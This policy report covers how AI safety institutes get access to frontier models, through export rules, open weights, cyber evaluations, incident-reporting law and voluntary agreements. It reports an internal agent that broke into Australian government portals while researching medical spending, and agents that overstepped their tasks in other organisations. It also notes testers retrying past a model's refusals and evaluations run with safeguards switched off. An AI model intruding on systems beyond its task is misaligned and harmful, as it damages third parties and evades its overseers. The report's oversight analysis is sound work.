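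The United States once had a rule that allowed some closed model weights to be held abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception under which companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export these weights to most destinations. Anyone storing the most advanced weights abroad would have had to meet strict security conditions. The rule exempted open weights and closed models weaker than the best open ones.

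Harvard Law Review writes that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, whereas Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, an institute can no longer rely on the exception for allies. The Commerce Department can still write to an individual company, as it did in June 2026, when it claimed control even over remote access. Mayer Brown calls that claim novel, but a developer would take a large risk by handing over weights on the assumption that Commerce would not object.

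China has proposed a clearer line between using a model and possessing its weights. Under draft export controls of 16 October 2026, companies would need a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying a restricted model on infrastructure abroad but not API access. Hosting a restricted model locally would therefore need a licence, even though it gives testers little more than an API does.

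### Open-weight models as a substitute

With an open-weight model, an institute gets nearly everything in the first row of the table without asking anyone, including a fallback that no foreign company can switch off. It can also practise containment, which Woodward and Rogoyski say any organisation can learn on its own infrastructure. It still doesn't get the training data or the developer's internal test reports, and the licence may restrict what it can do with the model.

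Open models are also cheap to test. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one 100-million-token run on a cyber range would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by retrying a few times.

But the substitute is always somewhat out of date. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for the open models it tested through most of 2025. It used 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and a smaller set of cyber ranges. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was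 released just under seven months before it.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been at the cyber frontier. Its lag there must therefore be more than seven months, so the headline range understates how far behind it is on long tasks. UK AISI also notes that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. It tested only cyber skills, and the same gap may not apply to biology or other fields.

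These results leave out the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and UK AISI warns that it can't predict from them whether open models will repeat that jump. The first evidence on this came in July from Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the launch. The testers had to use a hosted version, and they write that its setup limited which tests they ran. Without the weights, they faced the same drawback as with a closed model.

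The two tests were ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench is a Carnegie Mellon benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It gives credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
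| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The figure of zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven of ten. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is a steadier measure, and on it Kimi K3 is just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and well short of Mythos Preview. That is a lag of roughly five months, within UK AISI's estimate for earlier open models. Kimi K3 had not matched April's jump in performance, but it could sometimes complete the whole range, which no model had done before April.

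The testers disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, so these scores don't describe the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. The range had no active defenders and had a route to the target deliberately built in. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it has been given initial access.

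### What the lag hides

AI capabilities can change abruptly within four to seven months. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved UK AISI's Zero Energy range, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it reliably. An institute with an open model at Sol's level would have had good reason to think the range was beyond current AI, but would have been wrong as soon as Astra existed.

An open model also can't show how a particular closed model behaves. A closed model's tendency to take unsanctioned action comes from its own training, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers run on the companies' systems. An institute needs the developer's cooperation to test whether those classifiers can be bypassed. Open weights are most useful for practice and for estimating what attackers without access to closed models will soon be able to do.

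### How secure the open-weight route is

Foreign institutes test Chinese models mainly through published weights. CAISI gained access to Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, this way in late 2025, and both CAISI and UK AISI later gained access to GLM-5.2 the same way. Moonshot went on to publish Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Either home state could narrow this route.

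The Chinese draft would apply to any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds that no released Chinese model is estimated to meet the first test, since the largest training run used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceed two trillion parameters, and DeepSeek's and Z.ai's next releases may well do so too. The third test could cover many more models, because a high rank on a single measure, such as usage, might be enough.

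Weights that are already public are exempt, so institutes could keep the models they have, but their access to future ones is uncertain. Akin reports that open-source releases might qualify for automatic authorisation, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) cautions that companies can't yet rely on this. Companies must already register before they license listed weights to anyone abroad. The controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). If the final version discouraged open releases, foreign institutes would be left with API access to the best Chinese models, much as they are with American ones.

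The dispute in Washington is mainly about distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that administration officials have suggested they would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. A Lawfare article quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions are "on the table". It also mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and an industry letter opposing broad restrictions, signed by Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others.

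Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the American government had not put the Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and that procurement bans and technical defences against distillation were taking the place of a general ban. American restrictions wouldn't erase copies that a foreign institute had already downloaded, but they could cut off the American cloud services it runs them on. An institute without its own hardware couldn't then use the weights.

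## Incident reports and who receives them

Testing can't reveal every way a model will fail. An institute learns about many failures only after they happen, and often only the developer has seen them.

A useful incident report describes what happened, names the model, and lists the safeguards that were active, so that an institute can tell whether the public uses the same version. It also identifies the affected systems and people, so that someone can warn them. Finally, it explains the cause, which other models may share, and describes the remedy, which an institute may want to test for itself.

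The EU's Code of Practice comes close to this list. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the Code must report the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the root cause and any corrective action. California's reporting form is much shorter. Under Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of the event, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state could ask for more, but the law doesn't require a developer to explain the cause or the remedy.

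### Four kinds of incident

Reports of harm to a state's own citizens or systems are the most urgent, since the government may still be able to limit the damage. In the main example from 2026, described below, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics.

An institute also wants to know about harm in other countries, because people at home may be using the same model. By October 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 affected organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An institute in a country with no affected organisations had no claim to see these notices.

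A near miss is an event that could have caused grave harm but didn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it is not supposed to. If the alarm stops an agent before it reaches anyone else's server, there is no victim to complain, and outsiders will hear of the near miss only from the developer.

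The fourth kind is misuse by users. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese-linked group that used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. The paper also lists an allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged a user's violent conversations, that the company did not alert the authorities, and that the user later carried out a school shooting. A rule that covers only harm caused by AI would miss that case, because the model was a possible source of warning and not a cause of the harm.

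### The rules in California, New York and the EU

Three sets of rules require frontier developers to report incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | Same as California | A "serious incident", such as serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
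| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
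| May the recipient tell a foreign government? | The law lists only state and federal bodies | It may tell "other governmental entities", with foreign ones neither named nor excluded | Only under the Act's confidentiality rules, which require an arrangement with the foreign regulator |

The New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The EU deadlines of 2 and 15 days come from ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and the 5-day deadline comes from BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. BCLP, a law firm, attributes the deadlines to the EU AI Act, but Schwab and colleagues found none in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. A developer that hasn't signed the Code therefore only has to report incidents "without undue delay".

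American reporting thresholds are very high. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If an autonomous attack did $900 million of damage and injured no one, the developer would not have to report it as catastrophic harm. The theft of a model's weights would not count as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. New York's original bill was stricter on developers in some respects but set a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

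None of these rules makes a foreign institute the normal recipient of a report. The 24-hour rule in both American laws comes closest. It requires the developer to tell "an authority" appropriate to the incident, including any police or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and neither law limits this to American agencies. If a model put lives in Sydney at immediate risk, the Australian police might be the appropriate authority, though no one seems to have tested that reading.

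Incident reports submitted to California or New York are exempt from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised and aggregated information every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. A foreign institute could learn from these publications how many incidents there were, but probably not which models were involved.

New York is a more promising source than California. Its office may share incident reports. It may also share the summaries it normally receives every three months about the risks from developers' internal use of their models. These summaries could contain information about near misses. California receives similar summaries, but the clause that lets its officials share incident reports does not mention the summaries. Under the same clause, officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing anything.

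The federal government could become the main holder of incident reports. California can let developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, even if that rule sends no reports to California. New York can do the same, but developers must still send it copies of their reports. If Congress or a federal agency created such a rule, a foreign institute would probably have to ask the federal government for the reports California used to receive.

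### The Medicare breach

The Medicare breach is the best-documented case of a smaller state waiting for a report. In November, the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses these documents to reconstruct the events in Australian time.

In the early hours of 19 June, still 18 June in the United States, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

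OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The company explained that a model had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or kept its access, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

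The email covered what happened and who was affected fairly well, and it described the technical weakness, which the agency needed to know about to repair the portal. In the passages that Information Age quotes, OpenAI identified the agent only as "an OpenAI model". Nor did it explain there why the agent had attacked a government server while researching medical spending, which an AI safety institute would most want to know.

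The dates usually given, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart, but they come from different time zones, and the actual interval was about 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to report it.

All the deadlines run from discovery or awareness, so they should be compared with the 29 days. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, it would have missed each deadline by at least two weeks.

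| Rule | Deadline | How late the email was | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days | No, as the law was not in force and the harm was too small |
| EU Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 days | Doubtful, as the victim was outside the EU and the impact was rated low |
| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | 14 days | Probably not, as no one was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion |

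The last column matters most, because even if one of these rules had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to California, New York or Brussels, not Canberra. OpenAI probably broke none of the deadlines, because the breach was too minor to trigger them. SB 53's deception clause might have applied if the agent had deceived OpenAI itself and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the published timeline describes nothing like that.

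A shorter deadline would also have left most of the delay in place, because about two-thirds of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI began looking because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an American technology company, in July. To shorten that part of the delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents, including those they use only internally.

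### What happened after the email arrived

Services Australia noticed the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff confirmed the weakness after the weekend, on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. That day they also rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.

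Australia's AI Safety Institute found out on 19 September, nine days after the email and on the same day as the prime minister's office. The institute might have found out later if an aide to the responsible minister hadn't texted the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, to ask whether he had contacted it. He hadn't, because his team had focused on checking the report, fixing the weakness and looking for other intrusions. The aide suggested informing the institute on the following Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

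McDonald's priorities were reasonable for a cybersecurity team. But the nine days were a domestic failure, and a duty on OpenAI would not have prevented it by itself. A state that wants its institute to study incidents has to name the institute as a recipient, or at least require other agencies to forward what they receive to it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the handling of the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

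Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and then send regular updates. The company was reviewing agent tests going back to November 2025. KBC reports that Kwon credited the new real-time monitoring with allowing OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That would meet New York's 72-hour deadline and is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case, and OpenAI could abandon the practice at any time.

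Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, also appeared before the committee. He said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. The committee could not independently check this, just as Services Australia had no way to know about the June breach.

The Australian government was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents when OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome such a regime. The government also set up a task force and ordered a rapid review. By late November it was looking towards dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027 but had not enacted a reporting duty. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also proposed requiring developers to report incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

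### What other states require

Australia's lack of a binding rule is typical. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. Schwab and colleagues' survey of twenty jurisdictions supports the general point that binding rules are rare. However, they found recommendations for voluntary reporting in several countries, so the claim that no other jurisdiction encouraged it goes too far.

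They looked for four elements in each rule: a body to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a time limit, and a consequence for failing to report. They argue that no one can enforce the duty if any of these is missing. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, 19 of which state no consequence. Only three have both a time limit and a consequence. Two are EU rules on AI systems classed as high-risk, and the third requires Brazilian courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours. The EU's duty on general-purpose models, in Article 55, carries fines but sets no fixed time limit.

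Nine of the 27 provisions are aimed at the company that provides the model. Three of these are binding and in force, all in EU law. Australia addresses providers only through soft-law guidance, and the UK only through a non-binding evaluation template. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no reporting duty of any kind, even though Canada has an institute that could use the reports.

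Several states have adapted existing reporting channels instead of building new ones for AI. India lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that organisations must report to its computer emergency team within six hours. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial bodies to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion. Under South Korea's guidance for the financial sector, companies should immediately report an AI incident that has occurred or may occur if it could threaten the financial system.

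These channels are quick to set up, and the officials who run them already know the companies. But they normally cover only the kinds of events they were originally set up for. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI incident that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not trigger any reporting duty, however severe it is. Borrowed channels also send reports to the wrong people. OpenAI's email went to a channel for software weaknesses, where staff dealt with the weakness but nobody was responsible for the agent's behaviour.

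### Small incidents and near misses

California and the EU have the only detailed rules in force, so other states are likely to copy them. Gomez and colleagues argue that both sets of rules have the same gaps. They built a framework of eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied it to ten real incidents. Under the framework, five warranted escalation, two an alert and three no action. They then compared the framework's features with the wording of the two laws.

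Neither law requires developers to add up small incidents that share a cause. Users of xAI's Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode in the sample. One such image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but Gomez and colleagues rate the whole episode 4 or 5. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause.

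OpenAI's agents are perhaps a better example for a national institute. Services Australia considered the Medicare breach low in impact, and it may have been right about the damage. The more than 100 notices to organisations around the world are more serious because they suggest that the agents generally tended to exceed their tasks. A government that saw only the notice to its own agency could easily have missed this. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found none with a body responsible for combining reports from different developers.

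In most cases, both laws also require a report only after harm has occurred. A developer may see its model help someone design a biological weapon but can't see whether that person builds it, and the police might find the weapon without knowing about the conversation. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and propose that a short list of events always trigger a report, including help with such weapons, theft of model weights and loss of control. The World Health Organization similarly requires a report for even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues found only one current trigger that doesn't depend on confirmed harm, SB 53's deception clause.

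No law in either study requires near-miss reporting. The EU's Code defines near misses, but the provider decides whether one seriously undermines its earlier case that the model is safe enough. If the provider decides that it does, the AI Office may learn of it through an updated safety document rather than an incident report. The Korean guidance leaves less to the company's judgement, since a concern that an incident may occur is enough to warrant a report, but it is voluntary and covers only financial firms.

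The evidence for these gaps comes mostly from a close reading of the laws, which is adequate for showing that a duty doesn't exist but weaker for showing how many important incidents the rules would miss. Ten hand-picked cases can't establish that number, and Gomez and colleagues concede that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. Their severity ratings are not fully consistent, as they also write that the Grok episode did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm. The two studies also share authors and ideas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be.

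### Why governments often learn from the press

A state without a reporting law depends on what the developer chooses to tell it and on what becomes public. On 18 September, eight days after OpenAI's email, Australian officials were still using news reports to work out the company's disclosure policy. They had read that OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. A ministerial aide asked whether the Medicare breach was in either group.

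Governments can also delay telling other governments about incidents. McDonald planned to seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so publicity could no longer help an attacker exploit it, though similar weaknesses might have existed elsewhere. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach later in September. Until then, an institute in another country could have learned of it only through a private contact or a leak.

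Journalists sometimes learn of an incident before the developer does. Gomez and colleagues describe a group of Russian influence campaigns that came to light through intelligence work, investigative journalism and independent audits. Even pooled data from the AI companies would not have revealed the pattern. The EU's Code requires signatories to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases. An institute needs to do the same, whatever reports it is entitled to receive.

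### The case for delay

Developers have some good reasons to wait before they report. Kwon said the Medicare delay happened because OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first. By October, the company was using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, which cost more than $500,000 a day. Early reports can also be wrong, and the recipient has to spend time checking them. Services Australia took five days to confirm a report that turned out to be accurate. A small institute could not spend that long on every report from every developer.

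Reporting in stages solves most of this problem. Under the EU's Code, a developer sends an initial report, updates it every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. California and New York also let developers amend their reports. An unfinished investigation is therefore a good reason to keep the first report short, but not to delay it for a month. Kwon accepted this at the hearing, saying it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

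Security is a stronger argument against publishing a report than against sending it privately. If a developer publishes an unrepaired weakness, attackers can use it. But a system's owner can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about, and the Medicare portal stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. Some caution about telling institutes in third countries is justified, because each additional recipient could leak the information. The institutes could receive the model's name and a general description at once, and the technical details after the repair.

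Liability is probably an important concern for developers, although they say less about it. A report can be used as evidence against the company that wrote it, and Australia was considering whether the Medicare hack had broken its laws. One remedy is to separate reporting from punishment. India's guidelines propose a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty, and aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses.

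This seems a good trade for near misses, where no one has been harmed and the government would otherwise learn nothing. It is harder to defend for breaches, because victims would bear the loss. A state could instead reduce the penalty for companies that report promptly, while keeping them liable for the damage.

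## Voluntary agreements between institutes and developers

An institute that has no legal power to require access usually signs a memorandum of understanding (MoU) with the developer. The MoU states what each side intends to do, but normally neither side can enforce it in court.

### What follows when one side does not perform

If a developer promises an institute early access and then releases its next model without telling anyone, the institute can't sue and no regulator can fine the developer. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, contrasted the first American agreements with a bill then awaiting the California governor's signature that would have penalized violations. The institute can complain privately, or publicly at the risk of losing whatever access it has left.

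The British government's three published MoUs with AI laboratories all contain the words "voluntary, not legally binding", and Australia's MoU with Anthropic "is not intended to have legal effect". All four allow for separate agreements, which could be binding. A developer could therefore legally bind testers to confidentiality while its own promise of access remained unenforceable. If any such agreements exist, the parties have not published them.

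### What the published texts contain

Only one of the four texts includes a promise of access to models. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The text does not define "priority", which could mean access before release, access ahead of other testers or a quick response.

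The other three agreements are vaguer. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation on security "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) commits Anthropic and UK AISI to "continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks. The text published by the Australian Government (2026) provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute.

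None of the four agreements has a clause on models with their safeguards turned off. The Google agreement's confidentiality terms cover only privacy law and personal data, with no rules on trade secrets or on who may see test results.

The right to publish test results is also missing. Google DeepMind and UK AISI signed a separate research MoU on the same day in December 2025. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for Google DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, list joint reports and publications among its contents. But a joint report needs both sides' agreement, so this does not give UK AISI a right to publish unwelcome findings. Isaac and Larter also list shared access to the company's "proprietary models, data and ideas", while UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only data and ideas.

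No agreement text requires a developer to report incidents. Google and UK AISI plan to exchange information on "emerging security risks", which could cover an incident if Google chose to raise it. Australia's institute had no MoU with OpenAI at the time of the company's Medicare breach in June 2026. South Korea's institute signed one that month, becoming only the fourth to do so, after those of the United States, Britain and Japan, according to DigitalToday. Even an MoU worded like the Australian government's with Anthropic would not have guaranteed that OpenAI would notify Australia.

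The Google MoU lasts 36 months, and the other three have no end date. None has a notice period for withdrawal. The agreements are unenforceable, but a promise of 30 days' notice would still help an institute that is halfway through a test.

More specific wording would strengthen voluntary agreements. A developer can hardly break a promise of "technical exchanges", because almost any meeting fulfils it. If it instead promised to deliver each new model 20 business days before release, or to report any harm in the country within 72 hours, it would be clear when it had failed. The developer would still face no penalty, but the institute's government would have a specific breach to complain about.

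### The American benchmark

The US institute signed its first MoUs with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they provided for access to each company's "major new models" before and after release. This wording is firmer than anything in the British or Australian texts, although a developer could still argue that an update isn't "major". The US institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart when giving the companies feedback.

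By May 2026, the two companies had renegotiated their agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May. According to NIST, the agreements cover evaluations before and after release, joint research, and testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part and give feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI had by then carried out more than 40 evaluations, for which developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards.

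NIST announced both rounds of agreements in press releases that don't include their text, so it's unclear whether the companies have promised to provide models with their safeguards turned off or merely tend to do so. The emphasis shifted from safety in the 2024 release to national security and international competition in the 2026 release, which names no foreign partner. The agreements may still allow CAISI to share results abroad, but a foreign institute can't assume that they do.

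The length of access was still under discussion in August, when Money Today (2026) reported on an American proposal that companies give government evaluators up to 30 days with closed models that pose significant national security risks. External testers had only one week with some Claude models, but the proposal sets no minimum. It would also exclude open-weight models. Meta is not among the five companies with CAISI agreements.

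The American agreements are only loosely voluntary, because developers have strong reasons to stay on good terms with a government that can regulate or blacklist them. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* links the May agreements to officials' alarm at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. The agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over autonomous weapons, yet Anthropic still renegotiated its agreement with CAISI. A foreign institute can copy the wording of these agreements, but it cannot put the same pressure on American developers.

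Congress has not given CAISI permanent legal standing. An administration that lost interest could presumably close it, which would leave no one to carry out the agreements.

### What the UK has in practice

Britain obtained access before it signed any of the published agreements. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests* that by April 2024 Britain had secured commitments from eight developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Jackson quoted Anthropic's Jack Clark as saying that the company had worked with the British institute to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024. The American institute had no agreement with Anthropic at that point, and Britain signed its own MoU with the company eight months later.

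Since then, developers have continued to give access well beyond what their published agreements promise. Anthropic promised only to continue a research collaboration, but in April 2026 UK AISI evaluated Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was withholding from the public. OpenAI promised less in writing than Google, but it let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release with the model's cyber classifiers switched off.

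The explanation may be that private agreements contain the real terms, or that the relationship with developers matters more than any document. In either case, another state would not get the same access as Britain by copying the British texts word for word.

Microsoft announced its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI together in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the British agreement covers research on evaluating high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on how conversational AI treats users in sensitive situations. The company also refers to joint testing of its frontier models. NIST says the American agreement provides for evaluation before release, but Microsoft does not say this about the British one.

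Demis Hassabis signed the Google MoU as head of Google DeepMind, but the contracting party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

### What other states have

The table lists the main agreements that smaller states have announced. "None stated" means the published text or summary contains no such promise.

| State and developer | Who signed for the state | Testing | Incidents | Commercial or promotional content |
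|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Google, December 2025 | DSIT | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | None stated, but exchange on security risks | Gemini for government, a version of Gemini for English schools, science tools |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | DSIT | Possible safety research | None stated | Public-sector adoption, data centres |
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | DSIT | Continued research with UK AISI | None stated | AI for public services, help for start-ups |
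| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Industry department | Technical exchanges | None stated | Usage data, infrastructure, start-ups, skills |
| Japan and Anthropic, October 2025 | The institute | Exchange on evaluation methods | None stated | None stated |
| Japan and OpenAI, May 2026 | The institute | Exchange of views on evaluation and benchmarks | None stated, but dialogue on cybersecurity | None stated |
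| South Korea and OpenAI, June 2026 | The institute | Shared methods and benchmarks | None stated | None stated |
| South Korea and Anthropic, June 2026 | Science ministry | Evaluations of models and agents | Exchange on cyber threats | Public-sector adoption |
| Rwanda and Anthropic, three years | Government | None stated | None stated | Health, education, software tools and training |

Among agreements outside the UK, South Korea's with Anthropic is the most concrete about testing. DigitalToday reports that it includes attack-style tests of autonomous agents and assessments of misuse in Korean. Anthropic describes it more narrowly, as evaluating model safety in Korean and exchanging information on AI-enabled cyber threats. Neither account mentions unreleased models. Korean-language tests are valuable to a developer that can't easily run them itself, but an institute could run many of them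 through an ordinary customer account.

OpenAI and the Korean institute left their specific tasks and timetable to later talks. South Korea had asked for the relationship, and OpenAI at first agreed only to "actively review" the request, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. The official summaries of Japan's agreements are also modest. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes an exchange of best practices on how companies evaluate models. Its *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes an agreement to "explore opportunities for cooperation".

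A company can promise more in public than in the agreement it signs. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would take part in joint safety and security evaluations with Australia. Those words are not in the MoU. Anthropic may well intend to take part, but if it doesn't, Australia can't point to a broken promise in the text.

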